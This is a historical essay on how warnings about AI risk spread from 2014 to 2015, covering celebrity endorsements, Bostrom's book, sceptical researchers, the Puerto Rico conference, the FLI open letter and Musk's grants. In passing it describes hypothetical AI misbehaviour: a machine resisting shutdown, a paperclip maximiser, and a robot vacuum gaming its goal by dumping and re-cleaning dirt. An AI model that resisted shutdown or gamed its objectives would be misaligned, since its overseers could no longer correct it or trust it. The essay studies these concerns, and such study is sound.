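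The article also complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, and named FHI, CSER, MIRI and FLI. Although the advocates had already recruited all four authors to some degree, the newspaper's notes on them listed their posts, books and prizes but omitted their ties to those institutes. Tegmark had just founded FLI. The Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) pointed out that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board, and Wilczek had contributed to Bostrom's 2008 volume on global catastrophic risks.

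Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July. Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter on 3 August, about a month before its American release (Newcomb, 2014, *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*). He added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also reproduces a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that people were not just the "boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one.

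On 24 October, at an aerospace symposium at MIT, an audience member asked Musk whether he planned to go into AI. According to The Daily Dot's transcript, he guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulation. He then compared AI developers to the man in stories who summons a demon, sure that he can control it. The comparison appeared in headlines, including that of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Musk did not mention Bostrom in this answer, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* connected the two men and noted that Musk had also recommended *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book by the documentary film-maker James Barrat.

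Musk was not an AI researcher, but as an investor he could see more of the industry than Hawking could. He had put money into DeepMind before Google bought it, and into a smaller company called Vicarious. He said he wanted to keep an eye on AI and did not care about the return. In November 2014 a comment by Musk appeared briefly on the website Edge, warning that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was moving and that something seriously dangerous might happen within ten years at most. He added that the leading companies recognised the danger. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) asked Vicarious about this and concluded from the reply that the company was doing nothing about superintelligence. Investors hear things that outsiders don't, but they hear many of them from founders who have reason to make their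 progress sound fast.

Hawking spoke again on 2 December, in an interview about the new software that helped him write and speak. Asked about the simple AI it used, he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that a machine that matched people would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. This was Good's argument, which the April article had also made. Hawking depended on a program that predicted his next word, but this gave him no special knowledge of where AI was heading. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, the reporter named Musk as someone who shared the fear, but did not quote Hawking mentioning either Musk or Bostrom.

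The advocates quickly made use of this. That month Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, opened the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* with Bostrom's new book and the comments by Musk and Hawking, and quoted his colleague Yudkowsky further down. Two years earlier, Muehlhauser had conceded that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. Now he could start with famous names and introduce Yudkowsky once the reader was interested.

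On 28 January 2015 a Reddit user asked Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates replied that machines would first do many jobs for people without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to worry about. He said he agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Quartz reported his reply under the headline *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. Gates knew the software business well, but he was not an AI researcher either. Eric Horvitz, an AI researcher at Microsoft, the company Gates had founded, had said days before that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*.

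### Who cited whom

The table separates the sources that each speaker named from those that seem likely but that nobody mentioned at the time.

| Statement | Documented source | Inferred source |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, April 2014 | Good and Vinge | Contact with advocates through CSER and FLI |
| Musk on Twitter, 3 August | Bostrom's book | What he saw as an investor in DeepMind and Vicarious |
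| Musk at MIT, 24 October | None | Bostrom's and Barrat's books |
| Hawking to the BBC, 2 December | None | His April article and its co-authors |
| Muehlhauser, December | Musk, Hawking, Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky | None needed |
| Gates on Reddit, 28 January 2015 | Musk "and some others" | Bostrom's book |

The longest documented chain runs from Yudkowsky, whose work Bostrom's book credits, to Bostrom, then to Musk and then to Gates. The inference about Gates and Bostrom is fairly safe, though nobody has shown that Gates had read the book by January. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that Gates, on stage with Musk in China that spring, said he would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence*. In *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, Tegmark (2015) was pleased to add that Gates had called FLI's new research programme "absolutely fantastic".

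Hawking belongs to a separate branch, which goes back to Good through Russell and Tegmark. The two branches overlapped, because Bostrom also built on Good and his institute was one of the four the April article named. Even DeepMind was not a fully independent source for Musk. Its founders had known Yudkowsky since the 2010 Summit, and Bostrom thanked Hassabis in the acknowledgements of *Superintelligence*.

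By Goldman's reasoning, the three famous endorsements were much weaker evidence than three independent opinions. They were probably stronger evidence than one opinion, because Gates could easily have sided with Horvitz and Musk had seen some of the technology himself. But there is no sign that Musk, Hawking or Gates had looked for weak points in the argument, as Tallinn had done in 2010.

### Why a book could do what the essays had not

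Yudkowsky had been making much of the same argument online for over a decade. His essays were far longer in total than Bostrom's book, but they were spread over hundreds of posts and used their own vocabulary, so a professor who wanted to dispute them would hardly have known where to start. Bostrom set out the argument in order in one volume, with notes and references. Newspapers and academic journals, which rarely review blog posts, reviewed the book. Lecturers could put it on a reading list, and researchers could cite it without explaining who the author was.

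Bostrom thought the subject's reputation had kept scholars away. He told Khatchadourian (2015), for the *New Yorker* profile *The Doomsday Invention*, that it had traditionally belonged to "cranks" and that academics did not want to be mistaken for flaky people. He had not planned a whole book about AI, but while he was working on a broad survey of existential risks, the AI chapter kept growing, and he eventually pasted it into a new file. The resulting book was cautious in places where Yudkowsky would have been blunt. Bostrom wrote that many of its points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he did not know which.

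Bostrom's Oxford post lent the book some credibility before anyone read it. A Goodreads reviewer listed his institute, his professorship, his reading and his contacts, along with cover endorsements from Gates, Musk, Rees and Russell. The reviewer then suggested assuming that Bostrom "passes the background check" and moved on to the argument. By that time, Musk had told his followers to read Bostrom, and the publisher was using Musk's name to sell the book.

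A blogger who said he was obsessively familiar with the topic made the same point in a less friendly way. In Doof Media's *Superintelligence Manufacturing Credibility* (2015), he wrote that the book's purpose was simply to give the field credibility. He claimed that the book contained nothing new and that Bostrom had taken many of its most interesting sections from Yudkowsky "almost verbatim".

The central claims of Bostrom's book, including the ones behind the paperclip example, were familiar to anyone who had read Yudkowsky. In the 2008 Oxford volume, Yudkowsky had argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks large only to humans, and that an AI might cross it almost overnight. Bostrom uses the same comparison. Khatchadourian admired the book but said it was not meant to be deeply original. In his view, Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy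 to a messy body of ideas.

But Bostrom did add things, including a simple formula for how fast a machine might improve:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve further. Once the machine does most of the work of improving itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows only linearly. The formula shows where believers and sceptics disagree, much as Chalmers's premises had done, but it does not show that an intelligence explosion will happen, and nobody knew how to measure either quantity. Bostrom also examined other routes to superintelligence,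 such as emulating brains and genetically enhancing people, and he classified the possible ways of controlling a machine and described the weaknesses of each type.

Bostrom openly credited Yudkowsky. When he discusses which goals to give a superintelligence, for instance, he presents "coherent extrapolated volition" as Yudkowsky's proposal. Under this proposal, the machine would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In a *Book Review* of April 2026, another reader complained that Bostrom relied on Yudkowsky so heavily that he crowded out other thinkers, which suggests that the debt was easy to see. Yudkowsky seems to have had no grievance. In *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, he describes the book as the original book-length introduction to the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue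 the goals people intend.

Outside the book, Yudkowsky often went uncredited. In its account of the founding of the Singularity Institute, Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile refers to him as a "primary founder" who published a stream of writing on the dangers of AI, but doesn't name him. The magazine's readers therefore encountered Yudkowsky's ideas as Bostrom's.

The Oxford name alone does not explain the book's success, since Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter had the same publisher and did not attract comparable attention. Barrat's 2013 book, a whole volume on the danger written for the general public, did not have the same effect either. Bostrom combined a full-length book with the Oxford publisher and a professorship. His timing was also better, because neural networks had recently begun to beat older methods at recognising speech and images, and Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014.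 Three works are too few to show which of these factors mattered most. Musk's tweet must have increased sales, but nobody knows by how much.

Several eminent people praised the book, though some were close to Bostrom. The moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important. Parfit, one of the most influential philosophers of his time, had also been Bostrom's landlord. Ough describes how Bostrom took the master bedroom and collected the rent from the other lodgers. Parfit was a first-rate judge of arguments, but he knew Bostrom personally. Sam Altman, then 29 and newly in charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. He co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others in 2015, so readers who took the book seriously did not necessarily want to slow AI down.

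### "A.I. researchers know better"

Within days of Gates's answer, Popular Science made the obvious objection that none of the three famous men worked on AI, and mocked Gates, Musk and Hawking as a "dream team" for people who feared robots. The magazine asked four people who did build AI systems for their views: the two founders of Vicarious and two pioneers of deep learning, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. The writer said he had chosen them for their expertise, before knowing their opinions. That is the right way to choose experts, but four is a small sample.

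LeCun and Bengio thought superintelligence was far away and would not arrive by accident. LeCun also distinguished intelligence from autonomy, since a program can be very good at a task without having any wishes of its own. But he called Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted", and Bengio did not rule out danger in the more distant future. The article's headline overstated their confidence. In 2023 Bengio changed his mind about the urgency and became one of the most prominent scientists warning of catastrophe.

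Andrew Ng gave the objection its best-known form. Ng had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He had also served on the AAAI panel of 2008–09. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He argued that people might settle Mars in hundreds of years, and pollution there might eventually kill many of them, but nobody can do anything useful about it now. He was more worried about jobs. He was still using the comparison a year later (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

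The comparison depends on two assumptions, one of which is that dangerous AI is extremely distant. Ng's evidence was that translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people, so human-level AI would need very different ideas. That was a sensible inference in 2015, but his guess of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years now looks far too long. Experts on current systems were not especially good at forecasting even the near future. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that machines would need at least twenty more years of basic research to describe the content of an image. Khatchadourian reports that a month later Google announced a program that could caption photographs. Poggio replied that the program did not understand what it saw.

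Ng also assumed that people could wait and deal with the problem when it appeared. That would work for Mars, which would fill up slowly and visibly. Bostrom argued that a machine might improve too fast for people to respond in time, and that working out how to control it could take longer than building it. Muehlhauser said that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted to start early because they thought the safety work would take decades. Someone who accepted Ng's guess about dates would have had less reason to hurry, but the Mars comparison does not address the concern of someone who expected AI within fifty years and feared a sudden jump in its abilities.

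Ng was also answering a different argument from the one in Bostrom's book. He saw no way for software to "turn evil", and said that few people he knew thought they were on the way to sentient machines. When the technologist Ramez Naam asked four AI researchers about the warnings that May, one of them, Michael Littman of Brown University, dismissed predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us", according to Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*. Bostrom's paperclip machine, however, never wakes up and has no malice. Musk's talk of a demon was partly responsible for this misunderstanding, and the famous names drew researchers' attention to a version of the argument that was easy to dismiss.

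### Scott Alexander's list

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Naam and the others on 22 May 2015 with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He recalled that around 2007 people had told him to come back when anyone besides internet crackpots believed in the danger. After Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken, people then said that real experts did not believe in it. So he listed ten living AI specialists, along with Turing and Good: Stuart Russell, David McAllester, Hans Moravec, Shane Legg, Steve Omohundro, Murray Shanahan, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Richard Sutton and Andrew Davison.

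These are serious researchers, and several had held their views too long to have got them from Musk's tweets. Davison, who works on robot vision, had taken the singularity seriously since 2006. McAllester had chaired the AAAI panel's subgroup on control, and Moravec was writing about superhuman machines before the Singularity Institute existed.

But Alexander included anyone eminent who had made strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk", which are different beliefs. Going by the words he quotes, about six of the ten described a danger: Russell, McAllester, Legg, Omohundro, Shanahan and Sutton. Schmidhuber called Russell's concerns reasonable but was more interested in machines that rewrite themselves only when they can prove the change is good. Hutter foresaw that individual lives might lose value but didn't call for any precautions. Davison declined to offer much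 opinion. Moravec looked forward to robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs, so he agreed with the advocates about what might happen but not about whether to prevent it. For Moravec and Shanahan, Alexander relied partly on Amazon's descriptions of their books.

The ten were not entirely independent of one another either. Legg, Hutter and Schmidhuber had all worked at the same small Swiss institute, where Legg wrote his doctorate under Hutter. Shanahan and Davison were both at Imperial College London. Russell sat on the advisory boards of CSER and FLI. The passage from Omohundro cites Yudkowsky. Alexander thanked people from MIRI and FLI for their help and suggestions with the list. Two days later FLI publicised it in Krakovna (2015), *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, as an informative answer to what AI researchers think.

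Alexander's list leaves out how many people could have been on it. He set out to disprove the claim that no real expert took the danger seriously, and the list does that, but it can't show whether such experts were common. Naam's four names have the same problem. Grace (2017) made this point in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, which reported survey answers from 355 machine-learning researchers. She wrote that collections of quotations had shown that worry about AI was no longer a fringe view, but that she had found it hard to tell how opinion was distributed without knowing how many researchers there were in total.

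A 2014 survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller gave a rough measure of expert opinion. Muehlhauser reported the results for the world's most-cited living AI scientists, who on average gave a 40% chance that human-level machines would be good for humanity on balance and an 8% chance of an existential catastrophe. Only 29 of the 100 people approached replied, and those who took the subject seriously may have been more likely to do so. Even so, the typical expert seems to have thought disaster unlikely but far from negligible, a view that neither list of names conveys.

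One of Alexander's readers objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to become AI researchers, so their belief proves little. Alexander answered that a critic could distrust AI researchers as biased, but not also distrust everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. Another reader pointed out that both groups could be untrustworthy, for different reasons. An outsider would then have to examine the argument itself, which these lists were supposed to make unnecessary.

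Alexander worried that his list would make the field look more divided than it was. He thought sceptics and believers agreed that nobody should panic or ban AI research and that a few bright people should start on the problem. LeCun had said that even an unlikely and distant danger called for precautionary measures, and Horvitz had told an interviewer that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. This was a fair reading of both men, but it required them to agree on very little. On stage in China that spring, Musk had called for "vastly more effort" on making AI safe than on advancing it, which few people who built AI for a living would have accepted.

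## The Puerto Rico meeting, the open letter and Musk's grants

Musk, LeCun and Horvitz disagreed about how worried people should be about AI, but all three signed the same open letter in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) circulated it at a meeting in Puerto Rico, and within days Musk publicly promised FLI $10 million for the kind of research the signers had recommended. By July FLI had chosen 37 teams, several of them led by signers, to share about $7 million.

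### A conference without reporters

FLI was less than a year old and ran entirely on volunteers. Max Tegmark had founded it with Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard, and Meia Chita-Tegmark of Boston University. No one on the panel at its launch event did research on AI. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Future of Life Institute*, the actor Alan Alda moderated the event, and the panelists were two biologists, an economist, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Tallinn.

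FLI wanted AI researchers at its first conference. About 80 people came to San Juan from 2 to 5 January, according to *2015*, FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015). FLI kept journalists out and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission, so AI professors could discuss superintelligence with little risk of press coverage. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) adds that the organisers had planned the meeting at least six months ahead without alerting the press, and afterwards would not provide a complete list of attendees.

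The organisers' names also made the meeting easier to attend. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of eleven, including Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel. The committee also included DeepMind's three founders and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Nobody on it worked for MIRI or for Bostrom's institute at Oxford, although ten people from those two organisations appear in the group photograph. CSER helped to organise the event and Tallinn helped to pay for it, but a doubtful researcher would have recognised the committee's names more readily than Tallinn's.

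Tegmark (2015) described the aim in *Let's Get Prepared!*, an essay for the website Edge. He wrote that the most interesting question about AI "isn't what we think about it, but what we do about it". This was a practical way to run a meeting of people who disagreed, because they could discuss which research would be useful without first settling whether superintelligence was coming.

The programme had five three-hour sessions, with breaks of more than two hours for "free play" and discussion on the beach. The first session gave an overview, and the others covered the economy, the creation of human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. On Sunday morning, speakers discussed when and how people might build human-level AI. The organisers asked them to leave questions about whether such machines would have goals, and what would happen next, until the afternoon.

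The afternoon session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and the panel included Yudkowsky, Shane Legg of DeepMind, the Imperial College roboticist Murray Shanahan and Vernor Vinge. Long-term risk was one of several subjects at the meeting, but at least five of these eight people had already called AI a grave danger. Yudkowsky had shared a programme with eminent researchers before, at the Singularity Summits. This time leaders of the field had helped to organise the event, and its subjects included the danger he had been writing about for more than a decade.

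The funder Open Philanthropy had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments about AI risk. It paused that inquiry when it learned of the Puerto Rico conference and attended instead, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. In March it made AI one of its priorities.

### What the signers agreed to

The letter is short and cheerful. Its signers agreed that AI research was progressing steadily, that its effects on society would probably grow, and that the benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The only hint of danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The letter does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control,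 gives no dates or probabilities, and does not call for anyone to slow down. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reproduces it in full.

FLI put the details in an attached document with almost the same title. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, wrote the first draft, and more than a dozen others commented, including Horvitz, Selman and MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser. The table compares the two texts with what Bostrom and Yudkowsky believed.

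| Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's claim | Open letter | Attached research priorities |
|---|---|---|
| People may give a machine the wrong goals | AI must do "what we want" | A problem for present and future systems |
| A capable machine would try to avoid being switched off | Absent | A likely tendency, which researchers should learn to prevent |
| A machine might improve itself very fast | Absent | A research topic, with the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" quoted |
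| A superintelligence could destroy humanity | Absent | A question quoted from Horvitz's Stanford project |
| The problem is among the most important that humanity faces | Research is "important and timely" | Worth a "modest investment" |

The priorities document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), begins with jobs, self-driving cars, weapons and privacy. It then divides the technical work into four problems that any engineer would recognise:

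- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets them does not still behave badly.
- Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating it.
- Control means keeping people able to correct it once it is running.

The example for validity comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and which can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump its dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The robot meets its requirement, but the requirement was wrong because its owner wanted a clean floor. Bostrom's paperclip machine goes wrong for the same reason, but people can see the problem with the vacuum cleaner without believing in superintelligence.

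The second half of the document applies the same four headings to machines that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks. Under verification, it asks how a machine that rewrites itself could prove its next version safe. This is difficult because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own consistency, so the machine has no straightforward way to certify a successor that reasons as it does. Under control, the document asks how to build a machine that, unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, would not resist being shut down. It cites Bostrom's book, several MIRI reports and a talk that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave at the 2007 Singularity Summit.

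Frickel and Gross had predicted that a movement would do better if it fitted its ideas to the concerns of people already in the field. The document did this very well by presenting much of the advocates' technical programme as an extension of problems that AI researchers already had. The intelligence explosion comes last, just before the conclusion.

The drafters also avoided claiming that superintelligence was likely. They argued that its probability only had to be "non-negligible" to justify some research, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house. To warn against confident dismissal, they cited Ernest Rutherford, who said in 1933 that anyone hoping for power from atoms was talking "moonshine". The insurance argument supports a small research budget, but it doesn't show how small the probability can get before the research stops being worthwhile. Rutherford is also only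 one expert who turned out to be wrong, and there is no record of the dismissals that turned out to be right to compare him with.

The open letter was deliberately mild. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek all signed it, though they had written in an April 2014 article that the long-term effect of AI depended on whether anyone could control it at all. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), which sets the article beside the letter, calls the letter "rather modest". The four had wanted to alarm newspaper readers in 2014, but the letter was for AI researchers to sign and had to suit people who were not alarmed.

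### The signatures and the headlines

According to Conn, "essentially everyone" had signed the letter by the end of the conference. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced more than 70 signers on 11 January and described them as AI scientists and AI safety researchers. They included Horvitz, Norvig, AAAI president Tom Dietterich, and the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious. Within days, CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* reported more than 1,000 signers.

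Anyone could sign the letter. By the time AAAI's magazine reprinted it that winter, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed, including self-described filmmakers, health-care professionals and futurists as well as computer scientists. A reporter who covered the letter for Gizmodo mentioned in his article that he had signed it. FLI's web page now shows 11,251 signatures. The first 70 or so signatures are much better evidence of what AI researchers thought than the roughly 11,000 that followed.

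FLI probably chose the order of the names on its list, though the order could reflect who signed first. Russell is at the top, followed by the president of AAAI, the two chairs of the AAAI panel and Rossi. The founders of DeepMind and Vicarious come next, then LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning. Musk is 37th, Bostrom 45th, Hawking 46th and Yudkowsky 48th.

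Journalists put the famous signatories first. On 12 January, BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* began with "Scientists including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk" and went on to Hawking's earlier warning that AI could supersede humans. Despite the headline, the signatories had not pledged to rein in anything. A story by the technology site CNET, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, was headlined *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. Even the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015), written to celebrate two of the university's own professors, mentioned that Hawking and Musk had signed.

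Popular Science complained that reporters had read a harmless letter, interviewed none of the researchers behind it, and added old quotations from two men who did not work on AI. After Musk announced his gift, the magazine updated its article, admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence, or perhaps underestimated "just how panicked Elon Musk is".

Musk, an adviser to CSER, had spoken at the conference and signed the letter. On 15 January he explained his $10 million commitment by pointing to the other signers. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduces his statement that leading figures in the field considered AI safety important and that he agreed with them. In his video announcement, however, he talked about outcomes from which human civilisation might never recover, which were not in the letter.

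The publicity around the letter and Musk's gift made the support look broader than it was. Journalists used Musk's and Hawking's fame to make the researchers' letter newsworthy, and Musk used the researchers' expertise to justify his gift, which then produced more news about him. When FLI announced the grant winners in July, it said that seeing such widespread agreement had moved Musk to fund the programme. *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (2015), published that month on the Oxford Martin School's website, repeated his remark about the leading researchers. But Musk had been warning about AI since the previous summer, so the letter can't have convinced him, and the researchers had not said that they shared his fear. A newspaper reader could still have taken Musk's worry and the profession's apparent worry as two reasons for concern, each confirming the other.

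The money was still better evidence of Musk's sincerity than his tweets, because it cost him something. It also gave FLI an answer to people who thought the institute opposed technology. When a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, compared such warnings to Luddism, FLI replied in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that it aimed to keep AI research going by keeping it beneficial, and cited Musk's investment. Ten years later, FLI organised a call to prohibit superintelligence.

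### Where the money went

FLI opened applications on 22 January, a week after Musk's announcement. Most of the money was for technical work, and the rest for subjects such as economics, law and policy. FLI funded about one in eight of the nearly 300 applicants.

Musk's contribution to the first round could not exceed $6 million, and FLI had to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). This was a problem because one-year projects would use up the first year's money and leave the later years' money unspent. Open Philanthropy, with help from Dario Amodei, reviewed the applications and decided that too many good ones would be rejected. It added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total, and helped persuade some applicants to spread their work over more years.

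The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the winners, a mixture of AI professors and established advocates. Dietterich received money to study how a machine could recognize a situation its designers had not foreseen, and then act cautiously or ask for help. Manuela Veloso, a former AAAI president who had sat on the 2008–09 panel, planned to make robots explain their decisions. Heather Roff studied how people could keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, got $69,000 for a meeting on AI and the future of work.

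Other grants funded work that would have been unusual in most computer science departments. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wanted to build simplified mathematical models of a machine that would let its programmers correct its goals. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt's project was about how to divide effort between near dangers and ones that might be decades away. Anna Salamon, who had been on the Singularity Institute's staff in 2011, received $111,757 to teach "specialized rationality skills" to AI researchers. The largest grant by far, $1.5 million, or more than a fifth of the round, went to Bostrom for a centre at Oxford and Cambridge that would study AI strategy and policy. In the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial*, Bostrom said that Musk had "characteristically" decided to do something about a subject that others only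 talked about.

At least ten people in the Puerto Rico photograph later had projects in the winning group. This is unsurprising, because FLI had invited people who were interested in the subject, and some of them were the best qualified to work on it. Still, the people involved had close ties. Dewey had helped draft the research priorities and was heavily involved in running the competition, and his own institute won the largest grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was a friend and former colleague of one of its decision-makers, and that MIRI's new director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy was not an independent judge of the competition, since it co-funded the grants and knew many of the applicants. It attended the review panel's meeting and judged that the reviewers had consistently gone by the quality of the proposals, without favouring the advocates or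 the mainstream.

Open Philanthropy also acknowledged problems with the grant process. It found fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI had led it to expect. FLI told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants doubted that such small sums justified the long forms. Several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. This may be one reason few of the winners worked on deep learning, the method behind nearly all later progress in AI.

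It is hard to say what the research achieved. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists the round as completed, with a total of $6.5 million for 37 researchers, slightly less than the institute announced in July. Open Philanthropy did not expect to know with confidence whether the projects were succeeding, because it cared most about their long-term effect on the field. It also thought some would have found funding elsewhere.

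A few results are easier to trace. Russell's grant became part of the early funding for his centre at Berkeley. Katja Grace's AI Impacts, which later reported on a survey of machine-learning researchers, received $49,310. According to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015), this and a smaller grant from Bostrom's institute were enough to fund a part-time researcher until September 2016. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, proposed to train machines to act as a human overseer would want. He later helped develop the technique of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, which companies then used to make chatbots helpful. That is probably the most important work by anyone the programme funded, but he was already pursuing the idea when he applied, so the grant deserves only part of the credit.

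The programme most clearly changed what a mainstream researcher could do openly. Before 2015, a professor who wanted to study AI safety would have struggled to find a funder with a programme for it. Now the president of AAAI, Dietterich, had a grant to study it. When asked how the grant related to his office, he could tell Etopia News (2015), without mentioning extinction, that one of AAAI's purposes was to promote the responsible application of AI.

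### Why people signed

The signers' explanations differ. Selman, who helped organise the conference and contributed to both documents, told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria about AI and draw attention to nearer problems, such as the risk that a mortgage lender's software might break privacy law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. He said people could worry about superintelligence, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought a few people should study it, much as physicists might work out the effects of some cosmic disaster.

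Selman doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen because extra computing power often helps very little. If each new variable doubles the work needed to solve a problem, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more variables. This is a serious objection to the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit, though it applies only where the work grows that quickly and nobody finds a better method. Selman also thought it unclear whether computers would ever be great programmers or mathematicians, but later systems have shown that they can be.

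Krakovna, speaking for FLI, said the organisers wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines. Cecilia Tilli, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, wrote in Slate that the letter asked for a change in research priorities. She introduced the letter by saying she had signed it along with Hawking, Musk, Rees "and other artificial intelligence researchers", though none of those three was an AI researcher. In April Horvitz, whom reporters had treated as Gates's opponent, said on the radio programme *Science Friday* that accounts of their disagreement were overblown. Galef (2015), in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, was pleased that all three guests had stressed how much they agreed.

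The signatories of the 2015 letter agreed on something that AI researchers had accepted for years. Even the sceptical AAAI panel had seen value in research on verifying what complex systems might do. Horvitz and Selman could therefore sign without changing their views, as could LeCun and Bengio, who told *Popular Science* that same month that superintelligence was a long way off.

Nearly everyone at the conference signed, including people with views as far apart as Selman's and Yudkowsky's. If believers and sceptics were almost equally likely to sign, a signature was very weak evidence that superintelligence was dangerous. It was much better evidence for the letter's claim that making AI reliable was a worthwhile subject for research. Unusually, outsiders also had some idea how many people at the conference had been asked to sign. FLI has not said how many of the researchers it approached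 elsewhere declined.

Courtesy may explain some signatures. FLI had given its guests a pleasant weekend, and refusing to sign a letter so easy to agree with would have seemed rude. Courtesy is a weaker explanation for the signatures of LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, since none of them appears in the group photograph.

An interest in funding is harder to rule out. Musk did not announce his gift publicly until 15 January, after most of the leading researchers had signed, so they were not responding to an advertised offer. But according to Conn, he announced it at the end of the conference, and even before that, attendees could see that two rich donors were present and that the group was listing research to fund. Scientists also rarely object to a statement that their field needs more research. Since signing had no downside and might help, the hope of money could have encouraged people who already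 agreed. There is no sign that it led anyone to sign something they disbelieved.

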